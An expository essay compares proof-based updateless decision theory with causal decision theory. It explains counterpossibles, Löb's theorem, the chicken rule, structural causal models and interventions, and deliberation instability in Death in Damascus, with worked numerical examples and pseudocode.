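# Proof-Based Updateless Decision Theory and Causal Decision Theory: Two Formal Agents Compared

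## The question both theories answer, and the logic needed to follow them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and what it wants. An agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, has two options and doesn't know whether it will rain. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, say 10 for staying dry with free hands, 8 for staying dry while carrying an umbrella and 0 for getting soaked. *Expected utility* is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Carrying it yields 8 whatever the weather, so the agent should carry it.

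The weather does not depend on whether the agent takes the umbrella. In harder problems the probabilities shift with the option, and decision theorists disagree about what kind of dependence should count. According to Paul Weirich's *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theory (CDT) counts causal dependence and ignores merely evidential dependence. Proof-based updateless decision theory (UDT) counts logical dependence, meaning whatever the agent can prove follows from its choosing a given option. Both theories rank options by what would happen if the agent took them, but they interpret "would" differently.

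A deterministic setting shows why the word is hard. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, imagine a deterministic decision procedure inside a deterministic environment. The procedure is going to select exactly one action. What, then, are the consequences of the others? The programmer Vladimir Slepnev had put the same situation into code four years earlier: in Slepnev (2010), *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the agent is a program, the world is a second program that calls it, and the agent has the source code of both. Call the agent's program A() and the world's program U(), and let U() return the agent's utility:

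```
def U():
    return 1000 if A() == 1 else 5
```

Suppose that A() returns 2 when run. Then U() returns 5 on every run. No run of A() returns 1, so anyone who objects that A() chose badly, because returning 1 would have made U() return 1000, is describing a different program.

CDT avoids this problem by changing the model. A causal agent represents the world as variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with its own action as one of the variables. To evaluate an action, it removes the arrows leading into the action variable, sets that variable to the chosen value and calculates the effects. In the example this gives 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, so the causal agent returns 1. The method works even though the agent is deterministic, because the altered model describes a world in which something outside fixed the action, not what the original program computes. However, the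 change is local, so if another copy of the agent's program runs elsewhere in the world, that copy's output stays the same.

A proof-based UDT agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A() returns a, then U() returns u", without altering anything, and returns the action with the highest proven u. Here, the text of U() alone is enough to prove that U() returns 1000 if A() returns 1, and 5 if A() returns 2, so this agent also returns 1. The "if" part refers to the program rather than one physical instance of it, so it covers every copy of A() at once.

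Evidential decision theory (EDT), CDT's traditional rival, ranks each action by its expected utility conditional on the agent taking it. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes a hypothetical gene that makes people more likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99 to 89 per cent among carriers and from 11 to 8 per cent among non-carriers, yet on the usual reading EDT advises against it, because chewing is evidence of the gene. Soares and Fallenstein point out that determinism also creates a problem for EDT, since an accurate enough description of the world gives every untaken action probability zero, and probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event are undefined.

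### Impossible suppositions

A *counterfactual* is a conditional about what would have happened had things been otherwise, such as "if it had snowed last night, the train would have been late". On the standard account, due to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, this sentence is true if the train is late in the possible worlds most like ours where it snowed.

A *counterpossible* is a counterfactual whose "if" part is impossible, so there are no possible worlds where that part is true. Bjerring, in *On Counterpossibles*, uses the example of Thomas Hobbes, who thought he had squared the circle, which nobody can do. It seems true that if Hobbes had squared the circle, the mathematicians of his time would have been surprised, but false that sick children in the mountains of Afghanistan would have been thrilled. The Lewis-Stalnaker account makes both claims true, simply because there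 are no possible worlds where Hobbes squared the circle. Kocurek, in the survey *Counterpossibles*, treats this as a puzzle for standard theories of counterfactuals in general.

What a fixed program returns is a mathematical fact, so if A() returns 2, it is mathematically impossible for it to return 1. A UDT agent therefore relies on a counterpossible, a conditional with an impossible premise, whenever it considers an action it doesn't end up taking. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) brought this philosophical term into the discussion. It gives an example that intuition handles well. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are far harder to solve than their solutions are to check, but we can describe how internet cryptography would collapse if P equalled NP. That description would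 still seem right after someone proved that P ≠ NP. In formal logic, though, a falsehood implies every statement, so no consequence follows better than another.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the impossible supposition altogether in a critique of functional decision theory, a later relative of UDT. He asks why the agent should not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given option. Such agents exist, so this supposition might be true. The approach looks workable for an agent that is unsure which program it is, but it helps a proof-based agent much less, because that agent knows its own source code. For a proof-based agent, "I am an agent who returns 1" is either the same false statement about A() or a true statement about some other program, which U() does not call.

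### Proof, truth and Löb's theorem

A proof searcher looks for proofs in a formal system, usually Peano Arithmetic (PA). PA is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, covering zero, the step from one number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. A *proof* in PA is a finite list of statements in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to assign numbers to formulas and proofs, and the same technique turns a claim about a program, such as "A() returns 2", into a statement about numbers. If an ordinary program halts, PA can prove what it returns, because one can convert the record of the run into a proof.

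A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but the converse is false. For example, adding the false axiom "PA proves a contradiction" to PA gives a system that is consistent but unsound. The difference matters when agents act on proofs. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) considered an agent that does what the proof system has proved it will not do. He first wrote that this would make the system inconsistent, but changed the word to "unsound" after a reader's correction, because the agent's action makes the proved statement false without necessarily making the system prove a contradiction.

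The "if … then" of these proofs is the *material conditional*, P → Q. It is false when P is true and Q is false, and true in all other cases. Take the world above, with an agent that returns 2:

| Statement | Truth value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A() = 2 → U() = 5 | true | both parts are true |
| A() = 2 → U() = 1000 | false | true "if" part, false "then" part |
| A() = 1 → U() = 1000 | true | false "if" part |
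| A() = 1 → U() = 1 | true | false "if" part |

The last row is true, but any agent that relied on it would choose badly. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post illustrated this with the same world. Suppose the agent has a module that assigns 99 per cent probability to each of the statements "returning 1 leads to 1" and "returning 2 leads to 5". The agent then returns 2, and both statements turn out true. Truth is therefore too weak a standard for the conditionals an agent acts on, and someone replying in the same thread suggested that the gap between the true and the provable is central to decision theory.

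Provability has its own weakness, the *principle of explosion*, by which a contradiction implies every statement. Given both P and not-P, we can infer "P or Q" from P, for any Q, and then infer Q from "P or Q" and not-P. Now suppose PA proves that A() does not return 1. Assuming that A() does return 1 then produces a contradiction, so PA proves A() = 1 → U() = u for every number u, including both a million and minus a million. An agent that proves too early that it will not take an action can therefore prove any claim about the result of taking it. Much of the design of UDT algorithms is meant to prevent this.

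Logicians abbreviate the arithmetical statement "PA proves P" as □P. It is a statement about numbers like any other (some number codes a proof of P), which means that PA can prove things about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists three rules for the box that Martin Löb formulated:

- If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- PA proves that □(P → Q) and □P together imply □Q.
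- PA proves that □P implies □□P.

PA is sound, so every instance of □P → P is true: if PA proves P, then P is true. One would therefore expect this to be a fourth principle that PA can prove, but *Löb's theorem* shows that PA can prove □P → P only when it already proves P.

The result is easier to understand through Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this strength proves its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and add not-P to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that PA does not prove P. It can also prove that if PA does not prove P, adding not-P to PA does not lead to a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since not-P contradicts PA, PA proves P.

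Löb's theorem has odd consequences for a program that reasons about itself. Consider a program that runs through all PA proofs in order and returns 1 if it ever finds a proof that it returns 1. Let P be "this program returns 1". PA can prove □P → P from the program's code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P. The search therefore eventually finds a proof of P, and the program returns 1. If the code had 2 in place of 1 throughout, the program would return 2 for the same reason. A proof about a program's own behaviour can thus cause that behaviour, and Löb's theorem does not guarantee that the result is good. P is a variant of a sentence Leon Henkin asked about in 1952, which asserts its own provability. Löb showed that such sentences are provable, and hence true.

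### From timeless decision theory to proof search

UDT came out of LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. Yudkowsky had alluded there to an unpublished "timeless decision theory" (TDT). Wei Dai saw little hope that it would appear soon, so he posted his own synthesis, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), on 13 August (*Timeline of decision theory*). Six days later, Yudkowsky posted a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009).

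TDT keeps the causal graph and adds nodes for abstract computations. Yudkowsky describes two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Under the ordinary rules for causal graphs, someone who knows the complete starting state of each should treat any remaining uncertainty about the two displays as unrelated. Yet anyone who sees 56,088 on Mars knows that Venus shows the same number. Yudkowsky therefore gives the computation its own node, with both displays as its effects. A TDT agent chooses as though it set the node for the computation it is running.

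Dai dropped the graph and defined the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output. Its utility function covers a list of other programs, which represent the ways the universe might be. For each possible output, S estimates how those programs would run, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. The consequences of its choice extend to programs that never call S if they contain another routine that always gives the same answers. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition" subroutine makes the estimates, but did not specify how it works.

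The agent also never revises its probabilities based on X, hence the later name "updateless". A *policy* is a complete mapping from possible observations to actions, such as "umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise none". An *updateless* agent finds the policy that is best before it takes any observation into account, and then follows it. Dai's example was counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov introduced that March. An agent holds $100 and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent is asked to give up the $100. On tails, an accurate predictor pays it $10,000 if it would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it keeps its money. Judged before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050 and a policy of refusing is worth $100, so the updateless agent hands over the $100 even after seeing heads. Dai's first version chose an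 output for the input it received, whereas LessWrong's reference page, *Updateless Decision Theory*, defines the theory as choosing a whole policy.

Slepnev's post of August 2010 used proof search for a step that Dai had left unspecified. Slepnev credited the idea of "ambient control" to Nesov, who set it out the next month in *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010). A constant program takes no inputs, so its text determines its output. U() is such a program. Although it calls A(), the text of A() can replace each call, and then nothing in U() marks where the agent is. U() may also contain a predictor that is written quite differently from A() but always gives the same answer. An agent that considered only the part of U() labelled as its own action would overlook the predictor. Nesov concluded that the problem statement should leave the agent to work out from the two programs how the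 outcome depends on its action.

A reader asked Slepnev what the proof-based method adds to a much simpler one, which replaces every call to A() with a constant, runs the world program once for each constant and keeps the constant with the best result. Slepnev conceded that it adds little when the calls to A() are explicit. It helps when the world program contains a second program that provably returns the same value as A().

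Nesov replies to the determinism puzzle that the output of U() is settled, but the agent does not know it. An agent can discover most facts but cannot determine them. Facts about its own decision are different. It usually cannot infer them beforehand, but whatever it decides, it makes the corresponding statement true, along with everything that follows from that statement.

The agent reasons from both "A() returns 1" and "A() returns 2", one of which must be false. Slepnev uses explosion to argue that this doesn't lead the agent to contradictions. Suppose the search found two different utilities for an action the agent does not take. That action would then imply a contradiction, and therefore any utility, including one higher than the agent settled for. Given enough time to find that proof, the agent would have taken the action after all. The search therefore finds a single, coherent-looking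 consequence for each untaken action.

The argument guarantees the promised utility only for the action the agent takes, because that conditional has a true premise. For the other action, as the same commenter observed, the number the search found may not be the utility the agent would have received. The commenter doubted that this would ever make the agent choose badly. By December 2011 Slepnev had described how it could. The agent may find a proof of a "silly" conditional first, stop searching and act on it. That action makes the conditional's premise false, which makes the conditional true.

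## How causal decision theory works on a causal graph

The earliest versions of causal decision theory used conditional sentences where later versions use graphs. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, began with how people weigh a major decision: for each act, a person asks what would happen if she performed it. As Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the theory, they weight the utility of each outcome by the agent's probability for a counterfactual, and add up the results:

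EU(a) = Σₒ P(if I did a, o would happen) × u(o)

The formula assumes there is always a fact about which outcome an act would have. Suppose a bet on a coin toss costs $100 and pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If nothing settles how the coin would land, "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. Each then has probability zero, so the formula gives the bet a value of zero, the same as declining it. But anyone who takes the bet is certain to lose at least $99.

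David Lewis and Brian Skyrms avoided this by making the agent uncertain about chances instead of outcomes. Lewis's version of 1981 uses *dependency hypotheses*, each of which is a complete account of what the chances would be if the agent took each available act. Writing K for a dependency hypothesis and V(a, K) for the value of doing a if K is true, the formula is:

EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) × V(a, K)

Under a hypothesis that gives heads a chance of one half, the bet is worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5. Skyrms used the same sum, but his hypotheses describe the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence. In 1999 James Joyce, following Howard Sobel, allowed even the chances to be unsettled. His version takes the probability of each possible world and spreads it over the worlds that might result if the agent did a. Gallow shows that, under some technical assumptions, all these formulas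 agree when there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have. If only the chances are settled, the first formula can go wrong, as it does with the coin. The later versions still agree under similar assumptions. Versions based on causal graphs belong to the same family. In these, the counterfactual by stipulation holds everything fixed except the choice and whatever the choice causally influences.

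### From equations to do(a)

A *structural causal model* makes that stipulation exact. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, builds one from two kinds of variable. *Exogenous* variables represent everything the model does not explain, and have a probability distribution. An equation computes each *endogenous* variable from its *parents* (the variables with arrows into it) and its own exogenous variable. The exogenous variables must be independent of one another, so the modeller has to include in the graph any cause that two variables share.

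Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, uses an example from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop these models. A court may order an execution. The captain signals if the court gives the order, two riflemen X and Y fire if the captain signals, and one shot is enough to kill the prisoner. With 1 for "happens" and 0 for "does not happen", the equations are:

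```
order   := (exogenous)
captain := order
X       := captain
Y       := captain
death   := max(X, Y)
```

The sign := marks the direction of causation, from right to left. Suppose the court gives no order, so every variable is 0. To find out what would happen if X fired, we replace the equation for X with X := 1 and run the system again. The captain still does not signal, Y does not fire and the prisoner dies. If we instead learned that X had fired, we would infer that the captain had signalled and that Y had fired too.

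Ordinary language permits both kinds of reasoning. Stern imagines a football coach who watches the tape of a lost final and wonders how the game would have gone if he had called a different last play. He could ask what would have had to happen earlier for him to call it, but to call better plays he needs to know what the other play would have caused. Lewis tried to pick out this second reading by ranking possible worlds by similarity. He couldn't define the ranking in causal terms, because he wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals. The graphical approach takes the causal arrows as given instead of trying to explain causation that way.

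When the model is probabilistic, each variable has a probability given its parents in place of a fixed value. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, identify the causal graph with a way of splitting a joint distribution into factors, one for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

An intervention on the action variable A deletes A's own factor and writes a wherever A occurs as a parent in the others. This is the *truncated factorisation*:

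P(all variables except A | do(a)) = ∏ over xᵢ ≠ A of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ), with A = a

Summing out the variables of no interest leaves P(o | do(a)), the probability of each outcome under the intervention. The causal expected utility of a is then:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(a)) × u(o)

In the simplest case, a hidden state s influences both the action and the outcome. CDT then weights each state by its unconditional probability, P(s), while EDT weights it by P(s | a), its probability given action a. The CDT calculation is the same as Lewis's sum if the hidden states are taken as the dependency hypotheses.

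The earlier umbrella choice, with its 30 per cent chance of rain and utilities of 10, 8 and 0, shows the difference in numbers. Suppose the agent also has records of commuters in its town. The forecast predicts rain on 90 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. Commuters carry umbrellas on 90 per cent of days with a rain forecast and 10 per cent of the others. The graph is rain → forecast → umbrella, with further arrows from rain and umbrella into utility. The full distribution is

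P(rain) × P(forecast | rain) × P(umbrella | forecast)

and an intervention on the umbrella deletes the last factor. Rain keeps its probability of 0.3, so leaving the umbrella at home is still worth 7, against 8 for carrying it. Conditioning gives a different answer. Commuters without umbrellas have mostly heard a dry forecast, and it rains on only 9.4 per cent of them, so leaving the umbrella at home appears to be worth 9.06.

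| What the agent has heard | Leave it, by intervention | Leave it, by conditioning | Carry it |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 7.00 | 9.06 | 8 |
| forecast of rain | 3.41 | 3.41 | 8 |
| dry forecast | 9.49 | 9.49 | 8 |

CDT and EDT stop disagreeing once the agent hears the forecast, because the forecast accounts for the whole correlation between umbrellas and rain. They disagree only in problems where the agent cannot observe what links its action to the hidden state.

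### The agent as an algorithm

A causal agent is therefore a procedure that takes a graph, its probabilities, a mark on the node that represents the agent's action, and a utility function, and returns an action.

```
def CDT(graph, probabilities, action_node, utility):
    for each available action a:
        remove the arrows into action_node
        replace its rule with "action_node = a"
        compute P(o | do(a)) for every outcome o
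        EU[a] = sum over o of P(o | do(a)) * utility(o)
    return the action with the highest EU
```

The agent uses its observations to update the probabilities before it runs the procedure. Its only description of the world is the graph, and it never examines its own source code.

The procedure also works for actions that the model gives probability zero. Take the deterministic agent from the earlier example, which returns 2 in a world that pays 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. As a structural model, the example has two equations:

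```
A      := 2
payoff := 1000 if A = 1, else 5
```

EDT cannot condition on A = 1, because it has probability zero, and adding "A = 1" to these equations would contradict the first of them. The intervention instead replaces the first equation with A := 1, which avoids the contradiction, and the second equation then gives 1000. The truncated factorisation also avoids the zero probability, because the intervention removes the only factor equal to zero.

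However, whoever writes the model must know how the world would respond to action 1, even though the agent never takes it. The payoff equation has to cover that action, and no record of past runs could supply that part, since every run would show action 2 and a payoff of 5.

Everitt and colleagues face the same difficulty with evidential decision theory. They require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, because the agent cannot condition on an action with probability zero. They concede that this makes the model inaccurate, since the agents they study follow deterministic policies.

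Sjölander adds a distinction that many earlier definitions leave implicit, between the world and the agent's model of it. He gives each agent a variable M for its subjective model of the world and a variable D for the decision theory it follows. Let U be the agent's utility, and U(a) the utility it would receive if an intervention set its action to a. E stands for an expected value, and argmax for the action that makes the expression after it largest. His definitions are:

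- EDT: if D = EDT and M = m, then A := argmaxₐ E(U | A = a; m)
- CDT: if D = CDT and M = m, then A := argmaxₐ E(U(a); m)

The causal model now includes the decision theory as the equation that produces the action, so one can ask what would happen if someone intervened on D. Sjölander imagines a policymaker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, for instance through education, and ranks theories by the average utility that would result. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure if the agents' models are correct in the respects their theory uses and if the theory affects utility only through the action. The second condition can fail in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box with money based on how it expects the agent to choose and may respond to the agent's theory directly.

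The expectations in both definitions are averages over a population, which may be a poor guide for an individual. Suppose that 70 per cent of people would have a utility of 1 if they smoked and 0 if they didn't, and that the other 30 per cent would have 0 if they smoked and 1 if they didn't. If everyone follows CDT with a correct model of the population, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.7. If each person used a correct model of their own case, the average would be 1. Sjölander calls this *personal decision theory* and suspects that some writers on CDT had it in mind. Both groups choose by intervention, so the difference in average utility comes from what the agents know about themselves.

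Sjölander's framework also shows how the zero-probability problem affects EDT in a population. EDT agents with correct models all choose the same act, so in a population of only such agents, no one would take the other act and its conditional expected utility would be undefined. Sjölander notes a "touch of circularity" in assuming that the agents' conditional expectations match a reality that their own choices help to create. U(a) has no such problem, because its value does not depend on which act anyone takes.

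### Who draws the graph and marks the node

What a causal agent should do depends on the direction of the arrows in its graph as well as on the probabilities. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and causes unpleasant symptoms, and an agent deciding whether to pet a kitten. Suppose petting is worth 1, having the parasite is worth −10, half of all people pet kittens, and the parasite infects 50 per cent of those who do and 10 per cent of those who don't. If the arrow runs from parasite to petting, intervening on petting leaves the infection rate at 30 per cent. Petting is then worth 1 − 3 = −2 and abstaining −3, so the agent should pet the kitten. If people instead catch the parasite from kittens, the arrow runs the other way. Petting is then worth 1 − 5 = −4 and abstaining −1, so the agent should abstain. The joint distribution of petting and infection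 is the same in both cases, so the algorithm has to take the direction of the arrow as an input.

Marking the action node is harder. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate enough description of the world would contain no such node. It would show the agent as a collection of transistors, neurons or particles, and someone would have to decide which part counts as the agent's action. They expect this to be possible in many cases but difficult when the line between agent and environment is unclear, as when an agent distributes itself across several machines.

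The location of the boundary can change the agent's choice. For example, a controller might run the same program on three machines and open a valve if at least two of them vote to open it. Opening the valve is worth 10, and a machine's owner loses 1 if that machine votes to open. If the marked node is the first machine's vote, the intervention leaves the other two votes alone. Those two always match, so the first vote never changes the result, and voting to open only loses 1. Every machine runs the same calculation, so the valve stays shut. If the marked node is the combined result, opening the valve is worth 10 more than leaving it shut. The physical system is identical in both cases, and the CDT algorithm doesn't determine which node is right. A graph with a node for the program itself would treat the three votes as one choice, but someone would then have to identify every copy of the program.

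### Death in Damascus

Even with an agreed graph and a marked node, the ranking can shift while the agent deliberates. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) discusses the best-known case, which comes from Gibbard and Harper. A man in Damascus meets Death, who tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death follows an appointment book that was written weeks in advance from reliable predictions, and the man dies if the book names the city where he will be.

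Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the book be right 90 per cent of the time whichever city the man chooses. Write q for the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His probability that the book says Aleppo is then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. Going to Aleppo saves him if the book says Damascus, and staying saves him if it says Aleppo. An intervention on his journey does not alter the book, so:

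- EU(Aleppo) = 10 × (0.9 − 0.8q) = 9 − 8q
- EU(Damascus) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.8q) = 1 + 8q

| Credence in going to Aleppo | EU(Aleppo) | EU(Damascus) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 2.6 | Aleppo |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | tie |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.4 | Damascus |

If the man expects to stay, Aleppo looks better. Once he realises that he is about to leave for Aleppo, he concludes that the book probably lists Aleppo, and Damascus looks better. An evidential agent's preference doesn't reverse like this, since either city gives him a 10 per cent chance of survival and a value of 1.

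Skyrms modelled this kind of deliberation as a process in which the agent raises its credence in acts that currently look better than its overall expectation. Suppose that at each step the man adds 0.05 × (EU(Aleppo) − EU(Damascus)) to q. Starting from 0.2, his credence moves to 0.44, then 0.488, and settles at 0.5, where neither city looks better. If he reacts more strongly, with 0.125 in place of 0.05, q alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Armendt notes that continuous adjustment always converges in this problem, while adjustment in steps may need damping. The resting point need not be 0.5. If staying is worth an extra 1 because it saves the journey, the two expected utilities are equal at q = 0.4375.

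Frank Arntzenius and Joyce both hold that an agent should choose from the resting point, but for different reasons. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. A man who sets off for Aleppo while he still thinks it the better option can foresee that he will regret it. As Armendt describes Arntzenius's position, an ideally rational agent is always at the resting point, and the sequence of changing credences only helps us see that such a point exists. Arntzenius also treats acting with a credence of 0.5 in each city as performing a *mixed act*, a 50–50 gamble between them. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that the mixed-act proposal gives the wrong expected utility for many problems of this type, and tentatively prefers Joyce's view.

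Joyce argues that a rational agent uses relevant free information before acting. Each stage of deliberation gives the man such information about what he is likely to do, and therefore about the book, so he should keep deliberating until there is no more to gain. At that point the cities tie and he may pick either.

Armendt thinks CDT needs neither addition, because it correctly ranks the options by the agent's beliefs at each moment. He adds that stopping early can be rational when further deliberation has downsides. He uses this to answer Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case. Mary is considering whether to shoot a rival, where a hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. She knows that a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim. While she thinks she is unlikely to shoot, she might put the chance of hitting at 80 per cent, which makes shooting worth 6. Once she expects to shoot,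 she has evidence that she has the lesion, and if this lowers the chance to 20 per cent, shooting is worth −6. Egan concludes that CDT endorses an act the agent expects to turn out badly. Armendt replies that CDT endorses shooting only under Mary's initial beliefs, and ranks not shooting higher once those beliefs change.

This defends each ranking, but it means the action can depend on when deliberation happens to stop. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that CDT's dependency hypotheses leave out too much, and proposes a deeper change, functional decision theory.

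The deliberative replies also assume that the agent cannot foresee how it will break a tie, which the algorithm above does not guarantee. A program must have some rule for choosing between the cities when they tie. If the man knows that his rule is to stay put, q drops to 0, Aleppo is worth 9 and Damascus 1, and the cities are no longer tied. The resting point is therefore unstable for an agent that can foresee how it will break the tie, and an agent that can read its own source code may well be able to do so.

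## How proof-based updateless decision theory works

A proof-based agent takes two program texts, its own and the world's, and locates itself in the world by finding proofs about them. It doesn't need someone to draw a graph and mark its action, as a causal agent does. In the earlier valve example, the world program U() calls A() once for each of the three machines. From the text of U(), PA can prove that U() returns 9 if A() returns "open" (10 for opening the valve, less 1 for the first machine's vote) and 0 if A() returns "shut". The agent therefore opens the valve, and nobody has to decide which vote counts as its action.

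Slepnev's first version of the agent, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, is an ordinary program:

```
def A():
    best_action, best_utility = 1, minus infinity
    for each PA proof of at most L symbols:
        if it proves "A() = a implies U() = u" and u > best_utility:
            best_action, best_utility = a, u
    return best_action
```

The search is finite, so a computer could run it in principle, but it is infeasible in practice because an alphabet of 64 symbols gives about 10¹⁸⁰⁶ texts of 1,000 symbols to check. Slepnev conceded this and suggested that a more realistic agent would check proofs that others supply, for example in books on game theory.

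The limit L makes the program halt and also keeps the agent from finding a proof of its own decision. PA can prove what A() returns by retracing the whole run, but the run examines every text of up to L symbols, so a proof that retraces it is far longer than L. If the agent could easily prove that it won't take some action, it could use the principle of explosion to prove that any outcome follows from that action, and such proofs are valid but useless as a guide.

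Slepnev came to dislike the limit, because nothing in the text of U() determines how large L should be. But without a limit, an ordinary program could never finish searching for relevant proofs, so it would have to act on the first ones it found, which might be spurious.

### How a program can contain its own code

The definition of A() mentions A(), and the agent searches for proofs about its own text. A program can store instructions for rebuilding its text, but not a complete copy as one of its parts, since that part would be as long as the whole. More generally, by the logician Stephen Kleene's *second recursion theorem*, for any computable procedure f that turns one program text into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). Here f turns a text t into a program that searches for proofs about what t returns, so e searches for proofs about what e itself returns.

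The construction takes only a few lines:

```
def A():
    template = "..."
    my_code = fill(template, template)
    return search(my_code, world_code)
```

The string in the second line is a template: the text of the whole program, with a gap where the string would go. The function fill(x, y) copies y, in quotation marks, into the gap in x. Filling the template's gap with the template produces the full text of A(), including the line that holds the template. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text this way a *quine*. The world's text also includes the definition of A(), and the agent completes that text by the same method.

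*Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan, 2012) defines the agent as a formula of arithmetic instead of a program. It uses the *diagonal lemma* in place of the recursion theorem. For any property PA can express, the lemma gives a sentence that is provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has the property.

Although the agent has its own code, it cannot look ahead by running the world. If A() ran U() to see what happens, U() would call A(), which would run U() again, and neither would ever return. The agent therefore has to reason about U() by proof, without running it. U(), however, can run A(). The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* builds this asymmetry into its definitions of an agent and a world.

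### The oracle and the chicken rule

In 2011 Slepnev and Nesov replaced the limited search with a *provability oracle*, an imagined device that answers correctly whether PA proves a given statement. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* works like this:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() ≠ a":
            return a
    for each action a:
        find a u such that PA proves "A() = a implies U() = u"
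        if there is none: give up
    return the action with the highest u
```

The first loop is the *chicken rule*, under which the agent immediately takes any action that PA proves it does not take. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe. Nesov had worked out the rule that April, as an instruction to immediately perform any action that implies an absurdity. When Slepnev later posted a thought experiment with an oracle, Nesov noticed that the rule gave a much cleaner result there.

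If PA is sound, the agent never carries out this threat. Suppose PA proved A() ≠ a for one or more actions. The first loop would then return the first such action, making PA's statement about it false. A sound theory proves no false statements, so PA cannot prove A() ≠ a for any action.

The second loop can therefore find only one utility for each action. If PA proved both "A() = a implies U() = 5" and "A() = a implies U() = 6", it would also prove A() ≠ a. The agent then returns the action with the highest utility. This makes the "if" part of that action's conditional true, so U() returns the utility stated there. Slepnev applies the argument to Newcomb's problem with two short lemmas.

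The chicken rule ensures that PA stays consistent if we add the axiom "A() = a", for any action a, so each action has its own coherent account of what would follow from it. Nesov first thought this might solve a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, but soon became less enthusiastic. He noted that replacing A() throughout the world with an equivalent program that is opaque to PA would have much the same effect. But that requires finding every instance of A() in the world, and being able to do so would already solve the problem.

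*New report* (2014) announces a result by MIRI research associate Tsvi Benson-Tilsen about simple agents in a predictable world that know the order in which they search for proofs. Such agents can guarantee optimal behaviour only by playing chicken. Löb's theorem shows why they need this rule. Suppose an agent makes an exception for one action a, and does something else whenever PA proves that it won't take a. Let P be the statement "A() ≠ a". PA can prove from the agent's code that □P implies P, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P. The agent therefore never takes a, even in a world where a pays a million and everything else pays nothing.

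### Searching from the best outcome down

Soares and Fallenstein merged the two loops into a single search in 2015. They assume a finite list of possible outcomes and write E() for the environment, which this report calls U().

```
def UDT(U, A):
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
            if PA proves "A() = a implies U() = o":
                return a
    return the first action
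```

The function UDT takes the texts of both programs, U and A, as input, and the agent is the program for which A() = UDT(U, A). Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and the search tries Low first, then Med, then High. The oracle finds no proof that Low leads to 3, and none that Med does. It finds a proof that High leads to 3, so the agent returns High.

This version needs no separate chicken rule. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, it also proves that taking the action implies every outcome, including the best one, so the search counts it as a way to get the best outcome. The 2011 agent needs the rule because it accepts whichever single utility it finds for each action, and the one it finds for a ruled-out action could be very low.

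The ordered search attains the best provable outcome if PA is sound:

1. Let o* be the best outcome for which PA proves "A() = a implies U() = o*" for at least one action a.
2. The search goes from best to worst, so it stops at o* and returns an action a* for which PA has such a proof.
3. A() = a* is now true. The statement "A() = a* implies U() = o*" is also true, because PA is sound. Therefore U() returns o*.

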